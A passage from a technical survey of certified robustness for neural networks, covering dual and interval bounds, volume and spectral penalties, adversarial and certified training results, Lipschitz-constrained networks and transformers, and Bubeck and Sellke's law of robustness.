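The backward pass starts at the logit and works towards the input. It substitutes the lower line wherever $h$ has a positive coefficient and the upper line wherever the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function $r\cdot x'+q$ of the altered input $x'$. If every pixel can vary by up to $\epsilon$, the minimum of this function is $r\cdot x+q-\epsilon\|r\|_1$, where $\|r\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in $r$. This minimum is the lower bound on the logit. Applying the same method to the negative of the logit gives the upper bound.

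The lines depend on $l$ and $u$ for each hidden unit, which the same method computes layer by layer. This step takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input coordinate and another for every uncertain unit. Wong and Kolter needed about five hours to train a small MNIST classifier for 100 epochs, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Bounds for a small network

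Take a network with one input, two hidden units and two logits:

$$h_1=\max(0,x+2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x),\qquad z_1=h_1-h_2,\quad z_2=0.5\,h_1 .$$

Let $x$ vary between −1 and 1. The simplest way to bound the logits is interval arithmetic, which works forward through the network and records only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Since $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, it gives $z_1$ a lower bound of $1-1=0$ and an upper bound of $3-0=3$. $z_1$ cannot reach either bound, because $h_1=1$ requires $x=-1$, where $h_2$ is 0, and $h_1=3$ requires $x=1$, where $h_2$ is 1.

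The dual method keeps the connection between the two units. The first is always on, so $h_1=x+2$. The second has $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so its output lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x+0.5$. Therefore $z_1$ lies between $0.5x+1.5$ and $0.5x+2$, which means it stays between 1 and 2.5 over the whole input range.

| | Interval arithmetic | Dual method | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of $z_1$ | 0 to 3 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 |
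| Range of $z_2$ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Box volume | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The gap grows with depth. In a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, Wong and Kolter found that one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The dual method came close to this, whereas interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47, a range more than 600 times as wide. The dual method is usually tighter, but for $h_2$ alone, the fixed choice of lines gives −0.5 to 1, while interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 0 to 1.

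### The weight of one millionth

With ten classes, the penalty is 0.000001 times the product of ten interval widths. It equals 1 when the geometric mean of the widths is $10^{0.6}$, or about 4. Doubling every width from there raises the penalty to 1,024, and halving every width lowers it to about 0.001. Despite the small weight, the penalty therefore acts like a ceiling on the typical width, with little effect below it and an overwhelming effect above.

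The results fit this description. Wang and colleagues trained two different MNIST networks with the penalty, using different optimisers. At the end of training, both networks had average volumes of several thousand, and their penalty terms were only 0.006 and 0.009.

The ceiling depends on the number of classes. With the same weight, the penalty reaches 1 at a typical width of 100 for three classes and 1.15 for a hundred classes. A weight that works on MNIST therefore cannot be expected to work on a dataset with more classes.

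### Results on MNIST

In their first comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, using Adam. They ran each method once, with the same batches of images. The baseline is cross-entropy with an L2 penalty, and all figures are for test images.

| Method | Test error | Certified error | Average box volume | Tenth root of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
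| Baseline | 0.92% | 96.55% | 4.58 × 10¹² | 18 |
| Spectral penalty | 0.95% | 97.53% | 71.1 × 10¹² | 24 |
| Jacobian penalty | 2.74% | 71.73% | 44.5 × 10⁶ | 5.8 |
| Volume penalty | 2.26% | 12.62% | 5.53 × 10³ | 2.4 |

The volume penalty lowered the certified error by 84 percentage points and raised the test error by 1.3. Chance is unlikely to explain an effect that large, even with one run per method. But the comparison with the other penalties is not entirely fair. Wang and colleagues chose the weight of the volume penalty after several training runs and describe no similar search for the others. The network with the Jacobian penalty was also trained in three stages, first without the penalty, then with dropout and finally with the penalty, so its training differed from that of the other networks in more than the objective.

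The tenth roots of the volumes suggest that the billionfold fall corresponds to a typical output interval becoming about eight times narrower. This is a rough estimate because the volumes are averages over inputs. Smaller logits could explain part of the reduction, but not the lower certified error, because rescaling the logits does not change that error.

Some of the improvement may come from tighter bounds rather than a change in the network's behaviour. Certified error counts every image for which the dual method fails to prove stability, and the method can fail because its bounds are loose. In Wong and Kolter's MNIST experiments, where each pixel could vary by 10% of the brightness range, an ordinarily trained network had a certified error of 100%, although the strongest attack they tried produced an error of only 81.68%. For a network trained on their bound, the certified error was 5.82%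 and the error under attack was 4.11%. Training on a bound tightens the bound and also makes the network more robust.

The volume penalty probably had both effects. The Jacobian measure, which doesn't depend on the dual bounds, fell only from 17.47 to 7.75, a factor of 2.3. It describes the average slope at each input and need not shrink as much as the intervals, but the difference is consistent with looser bounds for the baseline. Wang and colleagues do not report errors under attack, which would help to separate the two effects.

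As with network A in the first worked example, the volume can also be small when one output varies widely. Training can even favour such uneven widths. The derivative of the volume with respect to one width is the volume divided by that width, so the penalty acts most strongly on the narrowest interval. With two outputs of widths 10 and 0.1, narrowing the second by 0.05 halves the volume, while narrowing the first by the same amount lowers it by 0.5%. A penalty on the sum of the widths would not have this bias. Wang and colleagues report only the volumes, so it is unclear how uneven the widths became.

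### A comparison with Wong and Kolter's objective

Wang and colleagues also compared their penalty with Wong and Kolter's original method, which minimises an upper bound on the worst loss within the input range. This time they used a smaller network, with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, and plain SGD, and again ran each method once.

| Method | Test error | Certified error | Average box volume |
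|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.38% | 91.23% | 1.27 × 10¹² |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 7.3% | 14.54% | 2.12 × 10⁵ |
| Volume penalty | 3.25% | 24.5% | 8.65 × 10³ |

Wong and Kolter's method gave a lower certified error than the volume penalty but a higher test error. Its box volume was about 25 times larger. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher test error to overfitting, but in their own results the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method made more errors on the training images (8.02%) than on the test images, which suggests that it underfitted.

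The comparison probably understates what Wong and Kolter's method can do. With a larger network and Adam, they reached a test error of 1.80% and the certified error of 5.82%, at twice the input range that Wang and colleagues used. Both errors are lower than the volume penalty's in the first comparison. Because the networks differ, this does not show which objective is better, but it gives little reason to prefer the volume penalty when the aim is a low certified error.

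### Low spread and correct worst-case predictions

The two methods rely on the same dual bounds but apply them to different quantities. Wong and Kolter bound the margins instead of the separate logits. If $\underline m_j$ is a lower bound on $z_y-z_j$ throughout the input box, the cross-entropy anywhere in the box is at most

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big),$$

and training minimises this bound. If every $\underline m_j$ is positive, no input in the box can change the prediction.

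In the small network above, suppose the first class is correct. The margin is $0.5h_1-h_2$, which equals 1 at $x=0$. Replacing $h_2$ with its upper line gives

$$0.5(x+2)-(0.5x+0.5)=0.5$$

for every $x$, so the dual method proves that the first class always wins. Even the exact box around the logits can't prove this. It allows $z_1$ to be as low as 1 while $z_2$ is as high as 1.5, although no single input produces both values.

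A linear classifier $z=Wx+b$ shows the difference in general. If $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$, the volume and the worst-case margin against class $j$ are

$$V=(2\epsilon)^m\prod_{k=1}^m\|w_k\|_1,\qquad z_y-z_j-\epsilon\,\|w_y-w_j\|_1 .$$

The margin depends on differences between rows, while the volume depends on each row individually. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities and margins stay the same, but the volume can increase greatly.

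The volume also does not depend on the label, so a network that gives every input the same wrong answer has a volume of zero and a certified error of 100%.

A network can have a low worst-case loss without a low spread. Suppose the correct logit ranges from 5 to 50 within the input box while nine others stay at zero. The worst loss is about 0.06, yet one output varies by 45. Once every worst-case margin is positive, multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 lowers the worst-case loss. Worst-case cross-entropy therefore rewards steeper logits, as ordinary cross-entropy does. It is more suitable when only the predicted class matters. Limiting the spread is more useful when another system uses the logits' numerical values, provided that the measure limits each output and not just the product of the output widths.

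### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training approaches the worst loss from below, because it trains on altered images that a search finds within the input box. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value, and repeats. Since the search may miss the worst input,

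$$\text{loss at the input found}\ \le\ \text{worst loss in the box}\ \le\ \text{loss from certified bounds}.$$

Training that minimises the quantity on the right is known as certified training.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a large change in the probabilities. It minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

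where $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy on the original image and stability. The second term is closer in purpose to the volume penalty than to Wong and Kolter's loss, because it measures how much the output changes and does not involve the label. In practice a gradient search approximates the maximum, so TRADES does not prove anything about the inputs that the search misses.

The lack of proof matters in practice. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with networks from certified training. The input ranges are in brightness levels out of 255.

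| Range | Training | Test error | Error under attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adversarial | 11.8% | 26.7% | 98.8% |
| 2 | Certified | 18.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 8 | Adversarial | 21.8% | 58.4% | 100% |
| 8 | Certified | 44.9% | 63.2% | 64.2% |

The adversarially trained networks were more accurate both with and without attacks, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them within its limit of 600 seconds per image. At a range of 2, their true worst-case error could lie almost anywhere between 27% and 99%. For the certified networks, the lower and upper bounds are close together. De Palma computed the certified errors on only the first 500 test images, which matters little for gaps this large.

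### Interval bound propagation and its successors

Certified training became much less expensive when Gowal and colleagues (2019) replaced the dual method with interval arithmetic, an approach known as interval bound propagation (IBP). If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the midpoints and half-widths before the ReLU are

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then sets any negative end of an interval to zero. Bounding a layer takes two matrix multiplications, compared with one for an ordinary forward pass.

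Training can tighten bounds of this kind. Wong and Kolter had dismissed them as too loose for robust classification, but they based this on networks with random weights. In the small network, the interval for $z_1$ is too wide because $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together but have opposite effects on it. If $z_1$ were $h_1+h_2$, interval arithmetic would give the exact range of 1 to 4. Training can avoid such cancellation, but that restriction also makes it harder to fit the data, which may be one reason for the high test errors of these networks.

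Methods that train with tighter bounds usually perform worse than IBP, even though tighter bounds might be expected to train better networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains this by citing two earlier studies. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues showed that interval bounds stay tight through networks trained with IBP, but not through networks trained with other relaxations.

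IBP still needs a careful schedule. Gowal and colleagues widened the input range gradually over hundreds of epochs and shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss as they did so. Later methods changed how training calculates the bounds or combined them with adversarial training:

- CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output.
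- SABR first finds an adversarial input, then propagates a smaller box around it.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss at an adversarial input and the loss from the interval bounds.

The training losses of SABR and MTL-IBP can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a prediction holds across the input range. A verifier has to certify each prediction separately after training. It splits the problem into cases by whether each uncertain ReLU is on or off, and bounds the output in each case.

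### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Each of these methods can trade accuracy for certified robustness, but researchers usually compare them at a single setting. In 2025, Mao and colleagues partly addressed this with CTBench, a benchmark that tunes every method systematically. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, went further by searching for the best trade-offs across a wide range, using three searches of 100 trials each.

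De Palma's CC-Dist instead starts from an adversarially trained teacher network. A second network learns to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer, while a loss based on interval bounds keeps the second network certifiable. The table shows selected results from both studies, with those for CC-Dist averaged over six runs.

| Dataset and range | Method | Test error | Certified error | Source |
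|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 of the brightness range | IBP | 1.48% | 6.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 20.13% | 35.46% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 18.41% | 35.57% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 49.02% | 64.65% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 44.82% | 64.95% | De Palma |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 60.25% | 69.33% | Kaulen and colleagues |
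| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 56.14% | 72.39% | De Palma |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 71.38% | 85.88% | De Palma |

Melis and colleagues also use a robust teacher, but train the second network to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its hidden values. In their experiments, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over matching hidden values, and they report the best certified results to date on several benchmarks.

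Progress depends heavily on the input range. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues reported a certified error of 47.15% for IBP in 2021, about 12 percentage points higher than the best figures in the table. At 8/255, they reported 65.03%, and the lowest published figure that Kaulen and colleagues list is 64.56%. Accuracy on unaltered images has improved more than certified error at this range, partly through better tuning. Kaulen and colleagues lowered the test error of plain IBP from 51.06% to 47.41% with almost no change in its certified error.

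Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images, as is common in the field. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the trade-offs were worse in almost every case. They conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated performance on new images. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, if they did not retrain the chosen networks on the full training set.

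Verification adds a lot of time after training. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours certifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change which trade-offs were best.

Certified error shows whether the predicted class can change, so these figures don't measure how far the logits move. De Palma suspects that ordinary ReLU networks are fundamentally limited on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, because methods that control the Lipschitz constant achieve better results there.

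## Limits on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network

A limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network holds for every input, whereas interval bounds apply to one image and one input range at a time. If the Lipschitz constant of the logits is at most $K$, a single forward pass gives the margin, and dividing it by $\sqrt2\,K$ gives the certified radius introduced earlier.

Brau and colleagues explain that knowing an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant is not enough. In an ordinarily trained network, the product of the layers' norms is too loose a limit to certify a useful radius, and a tighter estimate would help only if training had also moved the decision boundary away from the data. The network therefore needs layers that keep the product of their norms close to the network's true Lipschitz constant, and a loss that widens the margins under that constraint.

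A hard limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network excludes every network above it, however low its loss. A penalty on the weight norms does not set such a limit, because training can still increase the norms if this reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty.

### Estimating the spectral norm

Most of these methods need the spectral norm of each weight matrix. A full singular value decomposition is slow, so programs usually estimate the norm by power iteration:

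1. Choose a vector $v$ of length 1, usually at random.
2. Compute $u=Wv$. The length of $u$ is the current estimate.
3. Compute $W^\top u$, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along a singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

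which has singular values of 2.2882 and 0.8740, and start from $v=(1,0)$.

| Round | $v$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.2804 |
| 3 | (0.857, 0.514) | 2.2881 |

The estimate approaches the spectral norm of $W$ from below, because $W$ stretches no unit vector by more than this norm. A rough estimate is good enough to guide training, but a certificate based on it would guarantee slightly more robustness than the true norm justifies.

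### The spectral penalty

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added the squared spectral norms to the loss:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_2^2 .$$

The gradient of one penalty term is $\lambda\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the corresponding unit singular vectors. A gradient descent step on this term shrinks only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them. Because the weights change little between updates, Yoshida and Miyato kept their estimate of $v_1$ from one update to the next and found that one round of power iteration per update was enough.

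"Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning" (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) compared weight decay with a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, using four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for example, reached 69.7% with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better for the same network and dataset, reaching 71.8% against 70.9% for the spectral penalty.

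These results concern accuracy and do not imply a useful guarantee. In the MNIST comparison by Wang and colleagues, the spectral penalty did not lower the certified error. For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato also penalise the norm of the kernel arranged as a matrix, which can be smaller than the norm of the convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel of ones becomes a row of nine ones with norm 3, but the convolution multiplies a constant image by 9 away from the edges.

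### Methods that enforce a limit

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Projection lowers any singular value above the limit to the limit after every update. An orthogonal layer sets all the singular values to 1. The table applies each method to the matrix above, with a limit of 1 where the method has one. The two gradual methods take a single step that shrinks a singular value by 10%.

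| Method | Singular values afterwards | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.06 and 0.79 | Discourages large values |
| Spectral penalty | 2.06 and 0.87 | Discourages large values |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.38 | Enforces the limit |
| Projection | 1 and 0.87 | Enforces the limit |
| Orthogonal layer | 1 and 1 | Enforces the limit |

If every layer has a norm of at most 1 and no activation function increases distances, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It is difficult to keep the network from becoming far less sensitive than this. Spectral normalisation reduces the gain in the example's weaker direction to 0.38. If the weaker directions of ten such layers lined up, a signal in that direction would shrink about 15,000-fold.

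Square orthogonal matrices avoid the loss because they preserve the distance between any two inputs. ReLUs still discard part of the signal, so networks with these matrices often use other activations, such as the absolute value or a function that sorts pairs of neurons by size.

An ordinary gradient step would destroy the orthogonality. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to maintain it. The Cayley transform builds an orthogonal matrix from any matrix $B$ with $B^\top=-B$:

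$$W=\big(I+\tfrac12B\big)\big(I-\tfrac12B\big)^{-1}.$$

Training can then change the entries of $B$ freely. In two dimensions, off-diagonal entries of $-2$ and $2$ give a rotation by 90 degrees. No choice of entries gives a rotation by 180 degrees, because the transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of $-1$.

Björck's method instead corrects a matrix that is not quite orthogonal. In its simplest form, each step replaces every singular value $\sigma$ with $(3\sigma-\sigma^3)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

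### Cross-entropy with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Pay attention to your loss* that if the training set contains two classes and training drives the cross-entropy to zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without bound. This is because the logit gap has to tend to $+\infty$ at one point and $-\infty$ at another, while the distance between the points stays the same. In one of their MNIST runs, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

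Under a Lipschitz limit of 1, a logit gap $f$ can be large at an input only if the boundary is far away. The cross-entropy then has a minimum that some function attains, at least if the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region. Where that minimum lies depends on a multiplier $\tau$ inside the loss:

$$\ell_\tau=\log\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big).$$

Béthune and colleagues call $\tau$ the temperature, but a higher $\tau$ makes the loss more sensitive to the logits, the opposite of the usual convention, which divides logits by the temperature. Raising $\tau$ has the same effect as raising the Lipschitz limit by the same factor.

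The effect appears in a dataset with only two distinct inputs. Suppose 90% of the examples are positive and lie at $x=1$, and the other 10% are negative and lie at $x=-1$. The model is $f(x)=wx+b$ with $|w|\le1$. Both classes gain from a steeper slope, so $w=1$ at the minimum and only $b$ remains to be found. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{0.9}{1+e^{\tau(1+b)}}=\frac{0.1}{1+e^{\tau(1-b)}} .$$

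| | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1.57 | 0.11 |
| Decision boundary | −1.57 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Certified radius at $x=1$ | 2.57 | 1.11 |
| Certified radius at $x=-1$ | 0.57, around a wrong prediction | 0.89 |

At the lower temperature, the model misclassifies the rare class but has a much larger certified radius around the common one. It classifies both inputs correctly only when $\tau$ exceeds $\tfrac12\ln17\approx1.42$. If the classes were equally common, $b$ would be zero at every temperature, so the conflict comes from the imbalance.

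In the limit of low temperature, minimising the loss maximises the average of $y f(x)$, in which certified radii are positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Béthune and colleagues show that a classifier that maximises this average can be wrong on nearly half the data even when the classes do not overlap. As the temperature rises, training becomes more like ordinary training, with better accuracy on the training set and a greater risk of overfitting.

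They argue that Lipschitz-constrained networks have a reputation for inaccuracy partly because of the default temperature, $\tau=1$. With a well-chosen temperature or margin setting, a small constrained network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another fitted 99.96% of random labels on CIFAR-100, so the constraint does not prevent memorisation. These results are expected, because dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant produces a constrained network with the same predictions.

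### Transformers

Applying a limit to a transformer first requires changes to its architecture. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, made three main ones:

- **Attention scores.** Attention multiplies query vectors by key vectors, and the resulting scores determine how it mixes the value vectors. Because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, its slope can grow with the input. Newhouse and colleagues divide the scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as the root-mean-square size of each query, key and value vector is at most 1.
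- **Residual connections.** A standard connection adds a block's output to its input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double the bound. Twenty-four in a row could raise it by a factor of 17 million. A weighted average of input and output avoids this.
- **Normalisation.** They remove layer normalisation, so that every remaining operation has a finite Lipschitz constant over the activations that can occur.

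They then compared ways to limit the weights. One new method, spectral soft cap, lowers large singular values without computing a singular value decomposition. It applies two polynomials to the weight matrix, first $x-\alpha x^3$ and then $x+\alpha x^3$, which act on all the singular values at once. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.5 falls only to 0.499. The other new method, spectral hammer, finds the largest singular value and sets it to the limit. Several singular values can exceed the limit in a single update, so this method does not guarantee that all of them stay within it.

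The optimiser determines whether weight decay enforces anything. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate $\eta$. If the decay strength is $\beta$ and a matrix has spectral norm $s$, its norm after the next update is at most

$$(1-\eta\beta)\,s+\eta .$$

This equals $s$ when $s=1/\beta$, so a matrix whose norm starts below $1/\beta$ never exceeds it. For example, a decay strength of 0.1 limits the norm to 10. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, does not control the spectral norm of its updates, so the argument fails and decay only discourages large norms. Across 2,400 small training runs, Muon also reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Spectral soft cap also guarantees its limit under Muon.

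The largest experiment trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text from the FineWeb10B dataset.

| Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 8, with soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |
| None (standard baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |

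To match the baseline, the constrained transformer needed four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. The bound probably overstates the network's sensitivity by an enormous factor. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

A network with a low bound can have an accuracy above 21%. Dividing the last network's logits by $10^{263}$ would lower its bound to 10 and leave its accuracy at 39.5%, but its probabilities would be almost uniform and its cross-entropy very high. The table therefore shows what this training method achieved with particular limits and logit scales, and is little evidence of how well the best possible transformer with a bound of 10 would perform. Newhouse and colleagues chose the scales by trial and error and found no principled rule for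 setting them.

A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a lower loss on Shakespeare's text than a larger unconstrained one (1.29 compared with 1.47), though the unconstrained model may have been poorly tuned.

### Certified accuracy on images

Lipschitz limits have progressed further in image classification. The figures below are certified accuracies (100% minus the certified error) for Euclidean distance, usually with a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it about three times this radius, so these figures are not comparable with those for interval-based training.

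In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to two billion parameters from orthogonal matrices. Their optimiser multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal apart from rounding and approximation errors. A singular value decomposition removes these errors once per epoch. The network shifts some of its channels by one position to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that the only single-channel convolutions with wrap-around edges that preserve every distance are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

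The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. Neither used extra training images here.

| Dataset | BRONet, ordinary accuracy | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt, ordinary accuracy | LipNeXt, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

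Some of the gain comes from size, since LipNeXt has 256 million parameters in the first three rows and BRONet has about 70 million. But a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters still reached a certified accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10, so the new design helps on its own. Extra training images from a generative model also help. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10, and BRONet reached 40.7% on ImageNet, almost matching a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size that trained without them.

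Certified accuracy falls quickly at larger radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, the best LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network. At the same radius, making the network four times as wide still raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet.

### How many parameters a low Lipschitz constant needs

There is a mathematical reason to expect larger networks to do better. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any network that fits noisy data too closely. Consider $n$ independent training examples with inputs in $d$ dimensions and labels between −1 and 1. The theorem makes three assumptions:

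- The network has $p$ parameters of at most polynomial size in $n$ and $d$, and its output changes at a limited rate as they change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
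- The labels contain noise. Their average variance $\sigma^2$, given the input, is above zero.

Then, with high probability, every function $f$ that the network can represent satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $c$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error lies below the noise level.

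The main idea of the proof is to count functions. Suppose the labels are random signs and fix one function with Lipschitz constant $K$. Isoperimetry makes it unlikely that the function is near 1 at many inputs and near −1 at many others, so the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. Among $M$ such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most

$$M\,e^{-nd/K^2}=e^{\,\log M-nd/K^2}.$$

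A network with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection with $\log M$ proportional to $p$, up to logarithmic factors, so a good fit is likely only if $K^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 784 pixels per image. If we ignore constant factors, a network with 60,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28, and one with 47 million needs at least about 1. Halving this minimum takes four times as many parameters. The limit is close to the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function that fits $n$ well-separated points with $n(d+1)$ parameters.

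The theorem covers every function in the class at once, so it holds whichever objective or optimiser selected the weights. Jacobian penalties, volume penalties, orthogonal layers and training a small network to imitate a large one cannot produce a network that violates it. An objective can only avoid the theorem's condition by leaving the noise unfitted, for example by stopping early. A low temperature can have the same effect, as in the two-input example, where the model did not fit the rare label.

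Bubeck and Sellke stress that applying the formula to real data is speculative. Images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so MNIST's effective dimension may be much smaller than 784. Using rough guesses for the effective dimension, they estimate that robust networks need $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters for MNIST and $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ for ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt has $2\times10^9$ parameters. Its gains with size are consistent with the theorem but do not test it, since larger networks usually have higher ordinary accuracy too.

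The constants also affect whether the law applies to a given dataset. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which holds with probability $1-\delta$ if $n\epsilon^2\ge 4096\ln(16/\delta)$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and a probability of 99%, this condition requires about three million examples, 50 times as many as MNIST's training set has.

Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem assumes squared error and a single output, though they also give a version for other losses. *Four Extensions* covers networks with several outputs, which multi-class classifiers need. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) relaxes the assumption about the inputs. The limit on parameter size is necessary for networks with three or more layers, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies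 two-layer networks without it.

### Whether a global ceiling is too strict

A photograph classifier can be very sensitive to inputs that look nothing like photographs without harming anyone who uses it on photographs. A limit on the global Lipschitz constant restricts this sensitivity too, and the sensitivity can weaken a certificate based on the global constant, as with network A in the first worked example.

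Bubeck and Sellke's limit also concerns this global maximum. They point out that a function can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. One way is to take a smooth function that predicts the usual class and add a narrow spike at each mislabelled training input. The spikes make the Lipschitz constant huge, but in 784 dimensions halving a spike's radius divides its volume by $2^{784}$, so fresh inputs almost never fall inside one. If the training inputs are also far from fresh ones, small perturbations of fresh inputs will not reach a spike either. The theorem therefore does not rule out low sensitivity near new data, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between the Lipschitz constant and robust test error as an open problem.

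This is a good reason not to treat a large Lipschitz constant as proof of fragility, but a weaker reason to give up global upper bounds, because a local guarantee requires a separate calculation around each input, and a low average slope does not protect against a deliberate search for the worst perturbation.

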